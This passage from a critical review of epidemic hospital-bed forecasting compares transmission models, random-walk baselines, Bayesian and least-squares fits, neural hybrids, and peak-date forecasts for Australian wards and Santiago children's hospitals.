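| April | Peaked late in the month | The peak count fell inside the 50% intervals two to three weeks ahead |
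| Late May to June | Levelled off, then rose slowly | Continued decline, until late June |
| July | Peaked | About the right height, but still rising into August |
| Late July | Levelled off and fell | A fall, though slightly too small |

The July forecasts show why count scores are a poor guide to timing. In the forecast that came closest, recorded occupancy 15 to 21 days ahead fell within the 40% interval, but a planner would still have expected the worst weeks to come in August. Tobin and colleagues scored daily counts with the continuous ranked probability score and judged the timing by eye, so they report no timing error in days.

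Much of the error may have come from the case forecasts. When those were too high or too low, the ward forecasts tended to be wrong in the same direction. In June, the case models did not yet include the transmission advantage of BA.4 and BA.5, and the bed forecasts began to show growth only after the modellers added it. Tobin and colleagues found no evidence that the new lineages caused more severe disease, which also suggests that the error came from the case forecasts.

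The hospital model could have contributed to the forecast errors near the peaks. If hospitals discharge patients sooner or admit fewer of them when wards are full, the model predicts too many occupied beds until later data reflect the change. Rerunning the hospital model with the cases that actually occurred would separate its errors from those in the case forecasts, because any error that remained would have to come from the hospital model.

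Keeping the two parts separate let the team use an ensemble of case forecasts and improve each part on its own, but it also meant that hospital data could not be used to correct the forecast of infections. Ward occupancy in New South Wales had stopped falling almost a month before the forecasts showed growth. With a model that fits infections and beds together, as EpiBeds does, the team could have used this as evidence of rising transmission.

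The modular design also needs case forecasts as trajectories. Most forecast hubs publish only daily quantiles, and sampling each day's cases independently from those would understate the uncertainty in total cases, and so in the number of beds.

### Comparison with simpler methods

A forecast system should at least beat a random walk, which predicts that tomorrow's occupancy will be about the same as today's. The Australian system did so in most states and territories. But two to three weeks ahead, the random walk gave better ward forecasts in New South Wales, Western Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. It was also better everywhere at horizons of less than three days, probably because the Australian system's fitting procedure allowed some mismatch with the latest counts.

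New South Wales also had the best median score for ward forecasts. Both results are possible because its occupancy changed smoothly, which made it easy to forecast by any method. A few very poor forecasts probably also lowered the average. Two New South Wales forecasts had skill scores below −3, which on the usual definition means their error was more than four times that of the random walk.

Other evidence suggests that transmission models become relatively more useful for forecasts further ahead. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025) generated 324 epidemics with CovaSim, a program that simulates individual people, varying four properties of the disease and four patterns of mobility. Every 20 days they forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead with 14 models, and ranked the models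 by weighted interval score. In the table, a score of 0 would mean that a model always came first, and 1 that it always came last.

| Model | Average rank, 7 days | Average rank, 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression (hospital patients, cases and mobility) | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ARIMA (hospital patients only) | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Best SIR model with a hospital compartment | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SEIR model with mobility data | 0.38 | 0.37 |
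| Average of the last seven days | 0.62 | 0.56 |

All the compartmental models ranked higher at 14 days than at 7, and all the autoregressive models, which extrapolate from recent values, ranked lower. The change was small, and vector autoregression still ranked first at 14 days. A model can also rise in rank without becoming more accurate, because others drop. The average of the last seven days rose too, although it contains no information about transmission.

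Vector autoregression benefited from daily data on new cases and mobility. Its scores worsened steadily as Béchade and colleagues made those data less frequent, but the scores of the SEIR model with mobility did not worsen. The researchers therefore prefer the SEIR model when such data arrive only weekly, as they often do. This is a practical advantage of compartmental models, whose equations fill in what happens between observations.

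The study grouped forecasts by the value of Rt on the day, but did not score peaks. Vector autoregression did very well when Rt was above 1.2 and much worse when it was between 0.5 and 0.8, where six other models beat it. The SEIR model with mobility was best when Rt was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when Rt was between 1.2 and 3. The number of occupied beds keeps rising for a while after Rt falls below 1, so the best method may change around the time a hospital reaches its peak.

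Béchade and colleagues use this in an ensemble that changes its weights according to Rt. It had the best interval scores overall, closely followed by a simple median of all the models. On Swedish data from 2020, the average scores for seven-day forecasts were 73.8 for the ensemble and 77.4 for the median, and both beat the two best individual models. The median was usually accurate when the models' forecasts were close together, but its error could be small or large when they were far apart.

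The synthetic and Australian results differ on whether a transmission model helps two weeks ahead, probably in large part because the data differ. The simulated epidemics had no new variants or reporting delays, and they came from a program that itself models infection. These conditions favour models that represent infection. In Australia, a new lineage changed transmission during the test, and the case models took weeks to adjust. A transmission model seems to help at longer horizons if its assumptions about transmission stay true, and those assumptions are most likely to fail around a turning point.

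Real-time forecasts also had mixed results. In the US hub's evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts, which Béchade and colleagues summarise, about two-thirds of the 27 models beat a naive baseline, and the ensemble did best on average.

### Bayesian and least-squares fits at the turn

Karami and colleagues compared the two fitting methods on cases and deaths rather than hospital counts, and they scored predicted counts and interval coverage rather than peak dates. The Bayesian method did better overall before the peak, but the other method did much better in some comparisons close to it.

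In a simulated epidemic with an R0 of 2, all the methods predicted the peak correctly from data that ended just before it. With ten more days of data, ending just after the peak, the least-squares 95% intervals contained none of the next 10 counts and only 30% of the next 30, while the Bayesian intervals contained all of them. When R0 was 1.5, the Bayesian intervals at the peak contained only 40% of the next 10 counts, while the least-squares intervals never contained less than 80% of the next 10.

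In San Francisco's 1918 influenza epidemic, reported cases peaked on day 32. With data up to day 30, least squares predicted a later and much higher peak, while the Bayesian fits predicted the decline. The fits differed mainly in the estimated share of infections that doctors reported, which was 100% for least squares and 3% for the Bayesian fits.

In a city of 550,000, those shares allow at most 550,000 or about 16,500 reported cases. The share therefore plays the same role as the effective population size in the Mexican model, and the early data could not determine it. Least squares had estimated a very low share five days earlier and had predicted the decline. So two similar fits can give very different peaks, and more data do not always improve the forecast.

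When the data ended just after the peak of the 1896–97 Bombay plague, the Bayesian fits forecast a mild decline and least squares forecast further growth. For COVID-19 in Switzerland, no method predicted the trend from data that ended four days before the peak. Karami and colleagues also wrongly set the Swiss population to 47.3 million, more than five times its real size. The fit can compensate by estimating a lower reporting share, so the error may not have affected the forecasts much, but it makes the estimated share meaningless.

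These cases support using a Bayesian fit before a peak, mostly because its intervals are wider and reflect the uncertainty better. They do not show that it predicts the date better. In one simulated example, the Bayesian intervals failed exactly at the peak. With only six epidemics, a different choice of dates could also have changed the pattern.

### Fitted curves and neural hybrids

Some forecasters drop the transmission model and fit a curve to the counts. Storlie and colleagues place the first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in this group. It used the Gaussian error function, whose daily increments form a symmetrical bell. Such a curve must peak and then fall as fast as it rose. The French bed counts of spring 2020 rose quickly and fell slowly, so a symmetrical curve would have predicted that the wards would empty sooner than they did.

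Neural networks have the opposite problem, since they can fit almost any curve. *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* trains several designs on the first fifth of a simulated SIR epidemic and tests their forecasts of the rest. A network that learned the rates of change by itself fitted the training period almost exactly but failed to forecast what followed, even when it was given data on the susceptible, infectious and recovered groups.

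A neural network penalized for departing from the SIR equations made accurate forecasts from data on the infectious group alone. When immunity could wane, the same approach worked only with data on all three groups (susceptible, infectious and recovered). Another design, which kept the equations and used a neural network to supply their rates, reproduced simulated epidemics but missed the repeated waves in real data on influenza-like illness. The equations helped when they described the process that had produced the data.

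The paper's own model, EpiNode, splits the past series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder, then extends the trend as a straight line and repeats the seasonal pattern. Networks turn these signals into changing rates of transmission, recovery and loss of immunity for a compartmental model. On five data sets, EpiNode's root mean squared error was 21–63% lower than the strongest competitor's, and it was the most accurate at detecting peaks.

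The competitors ran with their default settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. EpiNode also suits recurring diseases better than new ones, because it can use a repeated seasonal pattern to predict when influenza will peak next winter, but a first wave has no earlier cycle to draw on. It produces a single curve, so it would give a hospital a peak date without a probability. It also treats the observed series as the number of infectious people, which is a poor description of hospital admissions.

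### Peak dates for children's hospitals in Santiago

The Chilean system of Henríquez and colleagues is unusual because it forecasts a peak date and they score that forecast. It uses the usual interval from early acceleration to peak and a seasonal SIR model, which they fit by minimising a penalised error rather than by Bayesian methods. The table compares the 2023 and 2024 peaks with forecasts made two weeks and one week earlier. It omits one hospital that had no peak in 2024.

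| Hospital and year | Actual peak | Forecast two weeks before | Forecast one week before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvo Mackenna, 2023 | 8 June | 13 June ± 13 days | 11 June ± 8 days |
| González Cortés, 2023 | 10 June | 5 June ± 10 days | 20 June ± 6 days |
| Félix Bulnes, 2023 | 15 June | 24 June ± 9 days | 29 June ± 12 days |
| Roberto del Río, 2023 | 21 June | 25 May ± 15 days | 28 May ± 12 days |
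| Calvo Mackenna, 2024 | 14 June | 21 June ± 7 days | 9 June ± 11 days |
| González Cortés, 2024 | 26 June | 17 July ± 9 days | 17 July ± 9 days |
| Roberto del Río, 2024 | 25 June | 18 July ± 12 days | 22 July ± 15 days |

By my reading of the table in Henríquez and colleagues' paper, the dates for these seven peaks were off by an average of 14 days at two weeks ahead and 15 days at one week ahead. I think the paper is therefore too generous in describing the dates as highly accurate two weeks ahead.

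The ranges, which are based on the spread of past seasons, contained the peak four times out of seven two weeks ahead and only twice one week ahead. In early June 2023, the forecast for Roberto del Río put the peak on a date that had already passed and was more than three weeks before the actual peak.

Forecasts did not reliably improve with more data. Three of the 2023 peaks were also forecast a month ahead, with errors of 2, 1 and 19 days, and at all three hospitals both later forecasts had larger errors. It is unclear which component of the model made them worse, because the paper's description of the weights contradicts its formula. Henríquez and colleagues write that past seasons have more weight at first and the SIR curve has more as the peak approaches, which would suggest that the SIR curve made the forecasts worse. The formula they print shifts weight from the SIR curve to past seasons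 instead.

The 2024 season was also abnormal. Chile had begun giving infants nirsevimab, an antibody against respiratory syncytial virus, and admissions were low and irregular. A forecast based on the usual time to the peak cannot account for such a change until its data include seasons after the change.

Results for six seasons between 2017 and 2024 look better. Across 23 combinations of hospital and season, the median error was seven days, and six errors were longer than two weeks. The average warning time ranged from 34 to 43 days across hospitals. However, Henríquez and colleagues measure these errors once the prediction has stabilised, which a forecaster can recognise only later, and they compare the prediction with the peak of a smoothed curve. This method gives an error of five days for Roberto del Río in 2023, although both forecasts in the table above missed by more than three weeks.

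A simple calendar rule would have been hard to beat. The seven peaks in the table all fell between 8 and 26 June, and predicting 15 June every time would have given an average error of six days. Choosing that date requires hindsight, but a forecaster could instead use the average peak date of earlier seasons, which Henríquez and colleagues already calculate as an input to their model. Their results do not show how accurate that average would have been on its own.
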